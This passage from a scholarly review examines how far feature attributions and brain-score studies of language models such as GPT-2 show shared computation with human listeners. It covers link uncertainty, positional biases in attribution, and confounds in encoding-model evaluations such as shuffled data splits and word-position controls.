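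Few pairs of words are as inseparable as this one, but weaker overlaps are common in language, so real models also have many ways to make similar predictions. For this reason, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, don't try to recover a particular model's scores when they can't examine the model. They trained a network on artificial datasets to estimate Shapley values from only the inputs and predictions. It did about as well as methods that had seen two to ten examples of the real scores. Whatever part of an attribution a method can estimate without seeing the model probably reflects the data more than anything distinctive about how the model works.

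*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* applies the same reasoning to science in general and concludes that neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that researchers have found the right mechanism. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, but a harder task helps only if it distinguishes between the candidate mechanisms. To choose between f and g, researchers would need text that contains one word but not the other.

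### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, think disputes about attribution often come from confusing two goals. An auditor studies a model to learn about the model itself, perhaps to find faults or check that it is lawful, while a scientist studies it to learn about what it represents. The auditor is sceptical and checks the model against known facts or standards, but the scientist has to trust it on unsettled questions. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want researchers to audit a model thoroughly before drawing scientific conclusions from it.

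The two goals also call for different inputs. An auditor may want to know what f does with "Burkina" without "Faso", because a user might type that. For a scientist studying ordinary text, the answer doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

Each part of a traditional scientific model stands for something, as a number in Newton's equations stands for a planet's mass, but the parts of a neural network usually don't. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They propose treating only the network as a whole as a representation of the world, and set out five steps for learning from it. They illustrate the steps with a researcher who wants to know how Portuguese pupils' grades in their own language relate to their grades in maths.

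1. State the question in terms of probabilities. Here, it is the expected maths grade of a pupil with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that a perfect predictor could answer it. The researcher's network also uses other facts about the pupils, so she needs to know how those facts vary among pupils with the same Portuguese grade.
3. Choose a calculation that gives the right answer for the perfect predictor and changes only slightly if the predictor does. A nearly perfect model will then give a nearly correct answer.
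4. Estimate the answer with realistic data. The researcher averages the network's predictions over pupils with each Portuguese grade. To get more data, she adds copies of the records with that grade moved by up to three points, which is about how much she thinks it could vary by chance.
5. Work out the uncertainty, both from the limited data and from the imperfect model.

The network predicted maths grades much better than a straight line did, with a mean squared error of 8.9 compared with 16.0. The answer was precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but unreliable outside that range, where there were few pupils. Estimating this uncertainty also required the untestable assumption that training would find the perfect predictor on average.

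GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token, and a perfect predictor would give the true probability of every token in every context. A model that predicts well can therefore help to answer questions about text, such as how much more likely "pocket" becomes when "key" appears earlier. But even a perfect predictor of text wouldn't be enough to show how a listener processes "key".

An encoding model predicts brain activity, so a question about which words accompany activity in a voxel could pass step 2. But Freiesleben and colleagues limit their method to associations. They point out that researchers studying explanation often describe how an input affects the model's prediction, which may not be how it affects anything in the world. They also developed the method for independent observations, but neighbouring words are related to each other, as are neighbouring brain scans.

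### Link uncertainty

If studying the model can't answer the question about the listener, researchers need evidence from outside the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding the world with neural networks, a much bigger one than their opacity (the difficulty of seeing how they work).

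The argument starts with a model that anyone can understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in segregated groups. This explained how people's mild preferences could segregate a city, but not whether they had done so in any real one. Although researchers understood the model from the start, they needed evidence about how people choose where to live to link it to real cities, and they found some only years later.

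Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's results can add to their understanding. Another classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Its developers cited its accuracy as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But its predictions also depended on grooming and on how people pose, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since the networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in what we can learn from them must come from the link.

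On this view, a faithful score for "key" describes one way a listener could anticipate "pocket", just as Schelling's checkerboard describes one way neighbourhoods could become segregated. In these terms, Guest and Martin's objection to inferring mechanisms from correlations is that it treats a possible mechanism as an established one.

Opacity and link uncertainty are harder to separate than the comparison suggests. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. It was the most accurate model available. Researchers trained a simpler model, with rules they could read, on the same data and found that it associated asthma with a low risk of death. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive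 care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they didn't put the network into use.

An attribution that credited asthma with lowering the predicted risk would have been accurate about both the model and the data, but acting on it could have killed people. Sullivan treats the case as one of link uncertainty. However, the researchers discovered the problem by reading the rules of a different model, because the network was too opaque to inspect directly. Researchers need to know which patterns a model relies on before they can tell which ones to check against the world.

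Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* distinguishes the external problem of connecting patterns in the model to the target from the internal problem of verifying that the extracted patterns are faithful to how the model works. The standard of evidence for each rises with the harm that a mistake could do. Researchers must solve both problems before they can use an attribution to support a claim about the brain.

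Michael Tamir and Elay Shech accept that some details of a model are as irrelevant as the colour of the ink on a map, but argue that others are like the map's layout, which matters to anyone using it. They also think that machine-learning models help us understand relationships in the data, and that we shouldn't expect them to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what researchers want to understand. Sullivan also treats relationships in the data as only a means to explaining something in the world. A model can suggest an explanation, which researchers then have to support with other evidence.

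Sullivan agrees with Tamir and Shech that researchers need to know less about the inside of a model if several explanation methods pick out the same features. Xie and Al-Moubayed's work on GPT-2 gives a reason for caution, because the results of their three methods matched one another much better than they matched the effects of changing the features.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified what researchers lack. Schelling invented his rule, but a neural network learns from observations, so it already has an empirical link to the world. Researchers lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns the network finds, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". This seems right in the pneumonia case, because the hospital records contained the link between asthma and survival but not the reason for it.

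Both kinds of uncertainty remain for claims about the brain. GPT-2 learned from text, so its empirical link is to text. An encoding model adds a link to brain recordings, but the mechanism behind any match is still unknown.

### Positions that matter whatever the words

Language models have several known quirks that can affect an attribution. Researchers can call something a quirk only if they show that it comes from the model and not from the scoring method, and different quirks need different tests.

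Many models direct a very large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so the model has to assign the weight to some token even if no earlier one is relevant. In models such as GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available from every position.

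Researchers can read attention weights directly from the model, so they don't need an attribution method to find an attention sink. It is harder to tell whether a high score for the first word means that the word matters or only its position. Replacing the word with an unrelated one of the same length in tokens is a better test than deleting it, because after a deletion the second word becomes the first and can take over as the sink. If the attention stays in place after the replacement and the prediction barely changes, the position, not the word, was attracting the attention.

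Attribution peaks at both ends of the context in several models. In their study of story listeners, Rahimi and colleagues identified the smallest set of context positions that held 60 per cent of each word's total attribution. With both gradient norm and gradient × input, this set included the first and last of the ten positions much more often than those in the middle. The two peaks were about equal in GPT-2, while in Phi-2 and Llama 2 the peak at the start was at least as high as the one at the end.

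The model's design may contribute to the early peak. Information from an early word can reach the final position directly or through any word in between. With ten words and two layers of attention, there are ten routes from the first position to the last, two from the ninth and one from the tenth. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh cite theoretical work showing that stacking layers favours early positions when each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. However, that work analyses attention rather than effects on the prediction.

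Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh therefore used conductance to measure each position's contribution layer by layer in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3. In the early layers, the last two of ten positions held about 30 to 40 per cent of the importance, compared with 20 per cent if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer almost all the importance was at the last position. The peak at the earliest positions was small and shrank after the first layers. In GPT-Neo it rose and fell from one early layer to the next, probably because the model alternates between layers that attend to all earlier words and layers that attend only to nearby ones. The main patterns were similar in windows of 50 words.

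The average pattern persisted after scrambling and was nearly identical across two stories, three encyclopedia articles and three scientific abstracts. The researchers conclude that it comes from the model and not from the structure of language. Scrambling shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the structure of the input text. But the model may have learned from ordinary writing that recent words are usually the most useful, and applied this to scrambled text too. Comparing the trained model with one that has random weights, or with one trained only on scrambled text, would show how much of the pattern the model learned.

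Scrambling can't rule out an artefact of the method either. If a scoring method always raised the last position's score, it would do so for scrambled text too. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh used only conductance, and acknowledge that other methods may capture something different. The average also covers hundreds of words, each of which has occupied every position, so it could be stable even if individual scores depended heavily on the words.

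*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares the biases of different attribution methods and finds that the method whose explanations differ most from the others is also the most biased. Bias towards certain positions doesn't go along with bias towards certain words, and in some cases one rises as the other falls. If a peak in attribution appears with one method but not with another on the same model and text, the method is at least partly responsible. Even then, the methods may be measuring different things, so the best check is to move a word to a new position, or replace the word in a given position, and measure how the prediction changes.

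### What the last layer can read

GPT-2's design explains the rise to nearly 100 per cent in the last layer more simply than a preference for recent words does. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the final position alone, so nothing the last layer computes at the other nine positions can affect the prediction. Their conductance must therefore be zero, as it would be in a network with random weights.

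The model may still have used the first nine words, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information from them into the final position. If the model used "key" to predict "pocket", conductance would correctly assign the whole score to the position of "her", but this would not be a score for the word "her".

Rahimi and colleagues also checked whether the way they combined scores across windows had created this pattern. They measured concentration within each window before combining the scores, and it still increased with depth. They conclude that the pattern is genuine but may come from the model's design rather than anything it learned. This is also why the last layer's scores amount to little more than a count of words. To measure each word's contribution, researchers would have to trace the scores back to the input or replace input words one at a time.

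### Words in pieces

A tokeniser, the program that divides text for the model, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. Suppose it divides "padlock" into "pad" and "lock". The model then has to process the word at two positions and combine the pieces, which it doesn't have to do for "key". People also recognise parts of words, but a tokeniser chooses its pieces by how often strings of letters occur, so the pieces may not match the parts people recognise.

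Splitting words into tokens also affects the output. Rahimi and colleagues explained only the first token of each upcoming word, so their scores before "padlock" would show what led the model to expect "pad", which could also begin "paddle" or "padding". When the first token in Llama 2 or Phi-2 contained only the space before a word, they explained the second token instead.

Here the model's quirk and the method's artefact can occur together, because adding up the norms of several tokens can inflate a split word's score. Giving the model the same word in whole and split form could separate them. If the prediction changes, the model is sensitive to the split. If the prediction stays the same but the word's score rises, the increase comes from adding up the norms. The test is imperfect because the model may rarely have seen a word split in an unusual way.

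### People also favour beginnings and endings

When people try to recall a list of words they have just heard, they remember the first few and the last few best. Psychologists call these the primacy and recency effects. Someone who believes that models and brains share computations could therefore argue that the peaks at both ends of the context are a similarity between the two rather than a quirk of the model.

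However, the human curve shows which words people can still report after the list has ended, whereas the model's curve shows which words influenced its prediction of the next word. A listener might forget the exact words at the start of a sentence and still use their meaning to anticipate the end.

The causes also appear to differ. A common explanation is that people remember the first words well because they have more time to rehearse them, and the last words because these are still in short-term memory. If people count backwards for half a minute before recalling the list, they largely lose the advantage for the last words but keep it for the first. GPT-2 doesn't rehearse, and every word in its window stays available unchanged, so a pause has no effect unless someone adds words to fill it.

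Even the beginnings differ between the model and a listener. A listener hears the story begin once and each sentence begin once. In the moving windows that Rahimi and colleagues used, almost every word in the story came first in some window, including words in the middle of a phrase. Moving the window by five words would also move the model's early peak by five words, but any special weight that a listener's brain gives to beginnings should stay at the start of the story or sentence.

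The objection still has some merit. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh cite research which finds that models use the middle of long texts poorly largely because of the demands of retrieving information during training. Human memory may have to meet similar demands, so the model and the brain could have similar curves for a related reason, even though one uses attention weights and the other uses rehearsal. That would be a similarity in what the two systems have to do, and it would not support the claim that a listener gave "key" the same weight as the model did.

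Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by changing one proposed cause at a time. They could speed up the speech, which leaves less time for rehearsal but doesn't alter the model's input. They could also train two models that differ only in whether their design produces an early peak. If both predicted the brain recordings equally well, the peak could not be the reason for the match.

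A more detailed pattern would also make a better comparison than a curve with two peaks, which many mechanisms can produce. In all four models that Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh tested, content words, such as nouns and verbs, had a larger share of their importance at the start of the window than grammatical words, such as "the" and "of", did. The grammatical words had a larger share at the end. Researchers could count positions from the start of a real sentence and test whether listeners show the same difference.

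## What it shows when a language model predicts brain activity

Most of the evidence that language models resemble the brain comes from their activations, not from attribution scores. Here too, a match between a model and brain activity can result from shared computation, a quirk of the model or a confound in the stimuli.

### The case for a resemblance

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), the most cited study of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1,600 activations per token at each layer, did best. In one dataset it explained all the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people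 understand language. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, so the researchers suggested that the transformer design itself might make a network's computations more brain-like.

Goldstein and colleagues also treated prediction as central to what GPT-2 and their podcast listeners had in common. Caucheteux and King used the recordings of 102 readers to find out what makes a model match the brain. They trained 36 transformers of different sizes on the same Wikipedia text, some to predict the next word and others to fill in missing words, and tested 32 of these designs at 100 stages of training. Across all the versions, accuracy at predicting words correlated at 0.57 with the fMRI brain score and at 0.77 with the score for magnetic recordings. For the middle layers alone, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.86. Accuracy also mattered more than the model's size, task or training time.

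But the best match to brain activity came from a less accurate model. Among the models that predicted the next word, the highest fMRI score, 0.056, came from a version that got 32 per cent of words right. The most accurate versions got 46 per cent right and had significantly lower brain scores. Even untrained models, which had learned nothing about language, averaged 0.019, about a third of the highest score.

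The magnetic recordings added evidence about timing. Features from a character-recognition network predicted activity in the visual cortex best about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. Features for individual words added most to the prediction at about 400 milliseconds, and a language model's middle layer, which combines each word with its context, added most at about one second. This matches the expected order of reading, in which a reader sees a word, recognises it and then fits it into the sentence. A single confound would not easily produce this order.

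The language model's features also predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which processes simple shapes and not meanings. Caucheteux and King suggest this is because the activations contain information about a word's position in the sentence and where sentences begin and end. Words were shown one at a time with pauses between sentences, so the display changed at the same points. In this region, the model's features added little beyond what the visual features already explained, which suggests a stimulus confound.

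### Neighbouring sentences in training and test data

Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In one dataset, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In another, five people with electrodes on their brains read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people in a scanner listened to eight stories.

Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the brain recordings before dividing them into training and test data, so the regression might learn from the first and third sentences of a passage and be tested on the second. Contiguous splits put each passage, sentence or story entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

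To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a control model that contains only information about which readings are close together in time. They gave each reading a 1 in its own column of a table and a 0 in every other column. They then blurred the numbers within each passage, but not between passages, so that a passage's second sentence also had smaller values in the columns for the first and third.

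With shuffled splits, this control matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets, even though it contains no words. With contiguous splits it scores zero, because the columns for a new passage are empty in the training data. GPT2-XL's scores also fell with contiguous splits but stayed well above the control's.

Neighbouring sentences usually share a topic, so the brain may respond to them similarly partly because their meanings are similar. The control's success therefore doesn't prove that GPT2-XL's match under shuffled splits was unrelated to language. But shuffled splits can't separate similarity in meaning from closeness in time, so a high score on them is weak evidence of either.

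Shuffled splits also changed which parts of the model looked most brain-like. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The two sets of layer scores had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers pooled the activations. A researcher who used shuffled splits to choose a layer for further study would probably have chosen the wrong one.

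Several of Schrimpf and colleagues' conclusions also disappeared with contiguous splits. Models that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer consistently beat models that also use later words. Better next-word prediction correlated with a higher brain score only when the comparison included static word vectors, an older technique that gives a word the same numbers in every context. Static vectors did badly at both tasks, which was enough to create the correlation. The two were not reliably correlated among the language models alone.

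The apparent advantage of left-to-right models also came from how Schrimpf and colleagues represented sentences. They used the activations at the last token, which in the passages was always a full stop. With this method, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than the others in 51 per cent of comparisons on the passages, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over the sentence, the figure was below 10 per cent.

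### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits don't remove every confound. For example, a regression can learn how brain activity changes at the start of one story and apply this to the start of a new one. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second control from position and word rate. For the passages, it used each sentence's position, from first to fourth, and its word count. For the stories, it used the number of words in each scan and several signals that rose from the start of the story and then levelled off. For the isolated sentences, which appeared one word at a time, it used only each word's position.

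On the passages, this control did about as well as GloVe, a set of static word vectors. It rivalled the language models on the isolated sentences and beat them on the stories. To measure how far the control and GPT2-XL explained the same brain activity, Hadidi and colleagues calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R² joint − R² control) / R² model

R² is the proportion of the variation in brain activity that a set of features explains in the test data. The joint value comes from a regression that uses the control and the language model together. Suppose the joint regression explains 0.10 of the variation, the control alone explains 0.08, and the language model alone explains 0.10. Adding the language model to the control raises R² by 0.02, which is a fifth of what the language model explains alone, so the control accounts for the other 80 per cent.

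The table gives the results for the three datasets. For the passages, the control for the trained model also included GloVe.

| | Passages | Isolated sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | fMRI, 10 people | Electrodes, 5 people | fMRI, 5 people |
| Material | 627 sentences in 168 passages | 52 sentences of eight words | Eight stories, 1,317 scans |
| Share of GPT2-XL's R² that closeness in time accounts for (shuffled splits) | Over 80% | Over 50% | Nearly 100% |
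| Share of GPT2-XL's R² that the simple features account for (contiguous splits) | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Share of untrained GPT2-XL's R² that position and word rate account for (contiguous splits) | Over 98% | Over 98% | Over 98% |

Adding trained GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions in only about 3 per cent of voxels for the passages and 5 per cent of electrodes for the isolated sentences. It did not improve them in any brain region for the stories. Three other language models gave similar results.

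The result for the untrained model undermines the idea that the transformer design is inherently brain-like. Even with random weights, GPT-2 adds a different set of numbers to each token depending on its position, so its activations contain information about position. Hadidi and colleagues found no voxel, electrode or region in which the untrained model significantly improved on predictions from position and word rate.

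The high percentages for the trained model are harder to interpret. In the worked example, the language model explains 0.10 alone and the joint regression also explains 0.10, so by the same formula the model accounts for 100 per cent of what the control explains. The overlap is common to both, so the formula can't show which of them the brain activity reflects. Researchers usually prefer the simpler explanation, but here position may itself stand for something linguistic. In the isolated sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who first reported this thought it reflected the reader building up the meaning of the sentence. A language model's activations might follow the same process, and word position, counted from one to eight, would then correlate with both.

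Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and several other reasons for caution. Their measure becomes unstable when the language model explains almost nothing, as it did for the stories. Large models are also more likely than simple ones to fit noise when there are few readings, so the comparison may be unfair to GPT2-XL. The researchers tried to limit this by giving small and large sets of features separate penalties in the regression. The high percentages show that, in these recordings, most of what GPT2-XL explains can't be distinguished from what much simpler properties of the text explain, but they don't show that the brain ignores everything else in the model.

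### Larger and more natural recordings

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier draft of the paper titled *Illusions of alignment between large language models and brains*. In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) calls the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worries that readers will apply it to the whole field. Nastase checked many other studies, including those by Goldstein and colleagues and by Caucheteux and King, and found that they had used contiguous splits. Nastase had worked on some of these studies and describes the selection as biased. But a wider survey in the published version supports Nastase's point, since only one of 28 studies that used other recordings had shuffled its splits.

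Nastase also argues that the three datasets are small and odd. Isolated sentences and short, simple passages give a language model little chance to use context, which is its main advantage over static word vectors. The pauses between sentences may also cause large swings in brain activity unrelated to the words. Failing to find a relationship in such data doesn't show that it is absent elsewhere. Caucheteux and King found that better word prediction went with higher brain scores in about 100 people, and Antonello and Huth found the same in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories.

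The choice of voxels could matter too. Schrimpf and colleagues, and later Hadidi and colleagues, looked only at regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. This test picks out voxels that are active throughout a sentence, but an encoding model has to predict how activity varies from one sentence to the next, and a voxel that is always highly active has little variation to predict. Language models also predict many voxels outside these regions well. Nastase suggests that the simple controls may do unusually well within the selected regions, and Hadidi and colleagues list this among their limitations.

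Many researchers already control for word rate. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax and Context* (2023), for example, first predicts the fMRI recordings from the loudness of the speech, the word rate and the frequency of each word. It then reports only how much the correlation rises when the regression also includes the language model's features, so the score can't come from word rate alone.

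The reply is weaker on position. Hadidi and colleagues found that few studies control for it, even among those that control for word rate. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth were the first to raise the problem, in 2023. They found signals related to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and left those scans out of their tests. Longer stories reduce the problem, because the opening makes up less of the data, but they don't remove it.

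The published paper takes account of much of this criticism. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and write that their finding doesn't mean the field as a whole has failed. They describe the evidence from other datasets on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than the paper's titles suggest. Language models do predict brain activity in new stories, often better than static word vectors, but researchers can't tell why from the three datasets behind the most famous claims.

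### Prediction or useful features

Antonello and Huth argue in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024) that the brain need not be predicting words, even where models that are better at next-word prediction have higher brain scores. For example, a model can better predict "pocket" after "Anna locked the door and put the key in her" if it has features that represent what keys are, which words refer to people and which kinds of word can follow "her". These features are also useful for translating the sentence or answering questions about it. If the brain uses similar features for any purpose, a model that has learned them well will match brain activity better, whether or not the listener was predicting "pocket".

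*Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations is Reflected in Brain Responses* (Antonello, Turek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, fits this view. It arranged many sets of language features in a space with only a few dimensions. A set's place in this space helped to predict how well it would match fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcast stories. The main dimension ran from simple word vectors to the middle layers of language models. A set's place depended on how it related to the other sets, which researchers could work out without deciding whether the brain predicts words.

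The results of Caucheteux and King are compatible with either explanation. Prediction and useful features improve together for most of a model's training, so we can't tell from a correlation between prediction and brain scores which of the two is responsible. The decline among the most accurate models is easier to explain if prediction is only a sign of useful features, because a model could gain its last few points of accuracy from patterns that don't help a reader. But someone who thinks the brain does predict could reply that the brain predicts less accurately than the best models, or predicts something other than the exact next word.

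To tell the explanations apart, researchers need models that have learned equally useful features from different tasks. Hadidi and colleagues found that models trained to fill in missing words matched the brain about as well as those trained to predict the next one. This counts against any special role for left-to-right prediction, but not against prediction in general, since filling in a missing word is also a kind of prediction.

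The distinction matters for attribution because a score for "key" describes how the word affected a particular prediction. If the model and the brain share only general features, such as the meaning of "key", the brain might have no corresponding prediction for the score to explain.

### Word meaning and grammar

Researchers can also test what the match reflects by changing the text the model receives while keeping the brain recordings the same. Kauf and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL and the dataset of short passages. They scrambled the words in each sentence, removed certain types of word, or replaced the whole sentence with another. The brain score depended mainly on content words, such as nouns and verbs. Removing words like "the" and "of" or changing the word order lowered the score much less. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the match depends mainly on the meanings of words and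 not on grammar.

Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, and Hadidi and colleagues note that theirs was the only one of eight such studies to report this clearly. Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the question with contiguous splits, using a set of features designed to isolate grammar. For each sentence in the passages, they generated 100 others with the same structure but different content words, then averaged GPT2-XL's activations across those 100. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, which is mostly their grammar.

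Position and word rate accounted for over 80 per cent of what these grammatical features explained, and about 55 per cent of what GloVe's word vectors explained. GloVe significantly improved on position and word rate in 7.6 per cent of voxels, while the grammatical features did so in almost none. There is therefore still some evidence that the brain activity reflects word meaning, but Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is unsuitable for separating meaning from grammar. The grammatical features could add little in these voxels even if the brain does respond to grammar, because grammar varies along with sentence length and position.

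AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with that of Kauf and colleagues. They followed eight versions of the language model Pythia, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 stages of training. At each stage they measured the brain score on five datasets and gave the larger models two kinds of test. One kind tested formal competence, or knowledge of the rules of language, for example that "the keys are" is correct and "the keys is" isn't. The other tested functional competence, which includes knowing about the world and reasoning about it.

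The brain score barely changed during the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked at about 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level until training ended at 300 billion. Formal competence also levelled off early, while functional competence kept improving, so the brain score was more closely related to formal competence. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language regions mainly represent the structure of language.

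This evidence is about timing, so it can't show that grammar caused the match. Anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would follow a similar curve, possibly including the basic meanings of common words. The brain score also began to rise before the formal test scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the tests may have missed gradual progress because they only count answers as right or wrong. But the early rise may also have come from something other than grammar. Since formal competence includes some knowledge of meaning as well as grammar, the conflict with Kauf and colleagues may be smaller than it looks.

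AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models with the reading times of 180 people. A model matches these times well if the words it predicts poorly are the ones people read slowly. Early in training, models that matched reading times better also had higher brain scores. After about 2 billion tokens this relationship faded, and in the larger models it eventually reversed. A high brain score therefore does not guarantee that the words a model predicts poorly are the ones people find difficult. This is a problem for using attribution scores to explain reading, because those scores depend on the model's predictions.

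A further difficulty is that untrained models also predict brain activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out entire topics of the passages dataset from the regression, a stricter test than holding out single passages. This halved the trained models' scores, but untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones. The untrained models did best when they could combine information from several tokens and had information about position. AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the ability to combine words in context drives the match. But their main analyses don't control for position and word rate, so the simpler explanation that Hadidi and colleagues found for untrained GPT2-XL could apply here too.

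### Networks trained on proteins

Another control uses networks trained on data other than language. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a network can learn to fill in missing amino acids much as a language model fills in missing words. Parra used recordings of six people reading 243 sentences, part of the same passages dataset. After correction for the noise ceiling, none of the protein networks scored above 0.03, while the weakest language model scored 0.23.

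Parra concludes that the match depends on exposure to human language. The result does rule out the idea that any large trained transformer would predict the brain equally well. But a protein network is a weak baseline, because its vocabulary was made for amino acids and it may hardly distinguish one English word from another. If it fails for that reason, we can learn little from its score about what the language models get right.

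The study also doesn't rule out the main confounds. Parra used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't say whether each passage was kept within a single fold, and the results don't include a control for position or word rate. Some of the 0.23 could therefore come from the sources that Hadidi and colleagues identified in this dataset.

In another test, Parra set the numbers that encode position in the language models to zero, which lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as evidence that structural information is important to the match, but the scores would also fall if they came largely from position itself. Removing this information may also have disrupted the models' activations in many other ways, since they had always had it during training. A more selective method is to remove one property from the activations and leave the rest as intact as possible, as Toneva's group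 did with word length.

### Reproducing the relations between brain regions

Brain scores can also fail to distinguish between models because they test one brain region at a time. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter test and tried it on vision. They compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second clips. With an ordinary encoding model, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Networks with very different designs and training also scored nearly the same.

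Höfling and colleagues therefore looked at how each region relates to all the others. For example, they used activity in one person's primary visual cortex to predict activity in every visual region of another person's brain. The resulting scores are the region's alignment pattern. These patterns were similar across people but differed between regions. A network layer that works like the primary visual cortex should have the same pattern, scoring high for the regions that the primary visual cortex predicts well and low for the rest.

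Suppose the primary visual cortex predicts activity in three regions, the first being itself, with scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Network A scores 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 on the same regions, and network B scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. An ordinary comparison on the first region would rank the networks equally. But A's pattern of scores has a correlation of 1 with the cortex's, because each score is half the cortex's, while B's has a correlation of about −0.43. B therefore predicts the primary visual cortex as well as A does, even though its pattern of scores doesn't resemble the cortex's.

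In the real data, people's patterns resembled each other more closely than any network's patterns resembled theirs. Some of the networks with the highest ordinary scores did especially badly on this comparison. Requiring a good pattern as well as a good score greatly reduced the number of candidate models for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may be enough if researchers want a tool for predicting brain activity, but that it isn't enough to show that the model computes what the brain does.

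They also relate this to the contravariance principle. A network may get a moderate brain score only because it has general-purpose features that any system would learn from natural images, even if it solves a particular task differently from the brain. Requiring the network to reproduce the relations between regions adds a constraint without making the task harder. This explanation is close to the one Antonello and Huth give for language, although the experiment concerned only vision.

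The test may be too strict for some purposes. The patterns of several regions resembled a separate map of the physical connections between brain areas, so they may partly reflect the brain's wiring. A network could perform the same computation as one region without reproducing that region's relations to all its neighbours. So failing the test is stronger evidence against a model of the whole visual system than against a model of a single step within it.

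### A battery of controls for language

Jia applied a similar test to language, along with three others. To count as aligned with the brain, a model's features had to meet all of these requirements:

- predict brain activity better than simple properties of the text and better than the best of several control versions of the features;
- reproduce the relations between parts of the brain better than the controls did;
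- lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a particular kind of information, such as how surprising each word is;
- come close enough to the reliability of the brain recordings themselves.

The result also had to hold across participants and recording sessions. A model couldn't make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another.

The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, the model's own features moved to the wrong time, and features from text with its words reordered. Jia made 146 final comparisons, using electrode recordings of people watching films or listening to a podcast and magnetic recordings of people listening to stories. None met any of the four main requirements. With looser rules, many would have looked like successes. In the prediction test, for example, the model beat the simple properties of the text in 196 of 414 comparisons,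 but it did not beat the best control in any of those 196.

Jia also tried the test on signals that should pass, to check that passing was possible. An artificial signal planted in the data met all four requirements. In one dataset, brain activity from one recording session passed the test of relations when Jia used it as the "model" for another session. But in the podcast recordings, one person's brain activity failed that test as a model of another's, so a language model's failure in that dataset is weak evidence that it works differently from a brain.

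The prediction test has a similar problem. Before Jia applied any controls, predicted and recorded activity correlated positively in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. Other researchers have found positive correlations in many datasets, so the features or recordings that Jia used may have been poorly suited to finding a match. Comparing a model with the best of many controls also makes success less likely when the scores are noisy. If a model and eight controls were equally good and differed only by chance, the model would come first in about one comparison in nine. No model met all the requirements even when Jia removed any one type of control, but each model still had the disadvantage of being compared with the best of the remaining controls.

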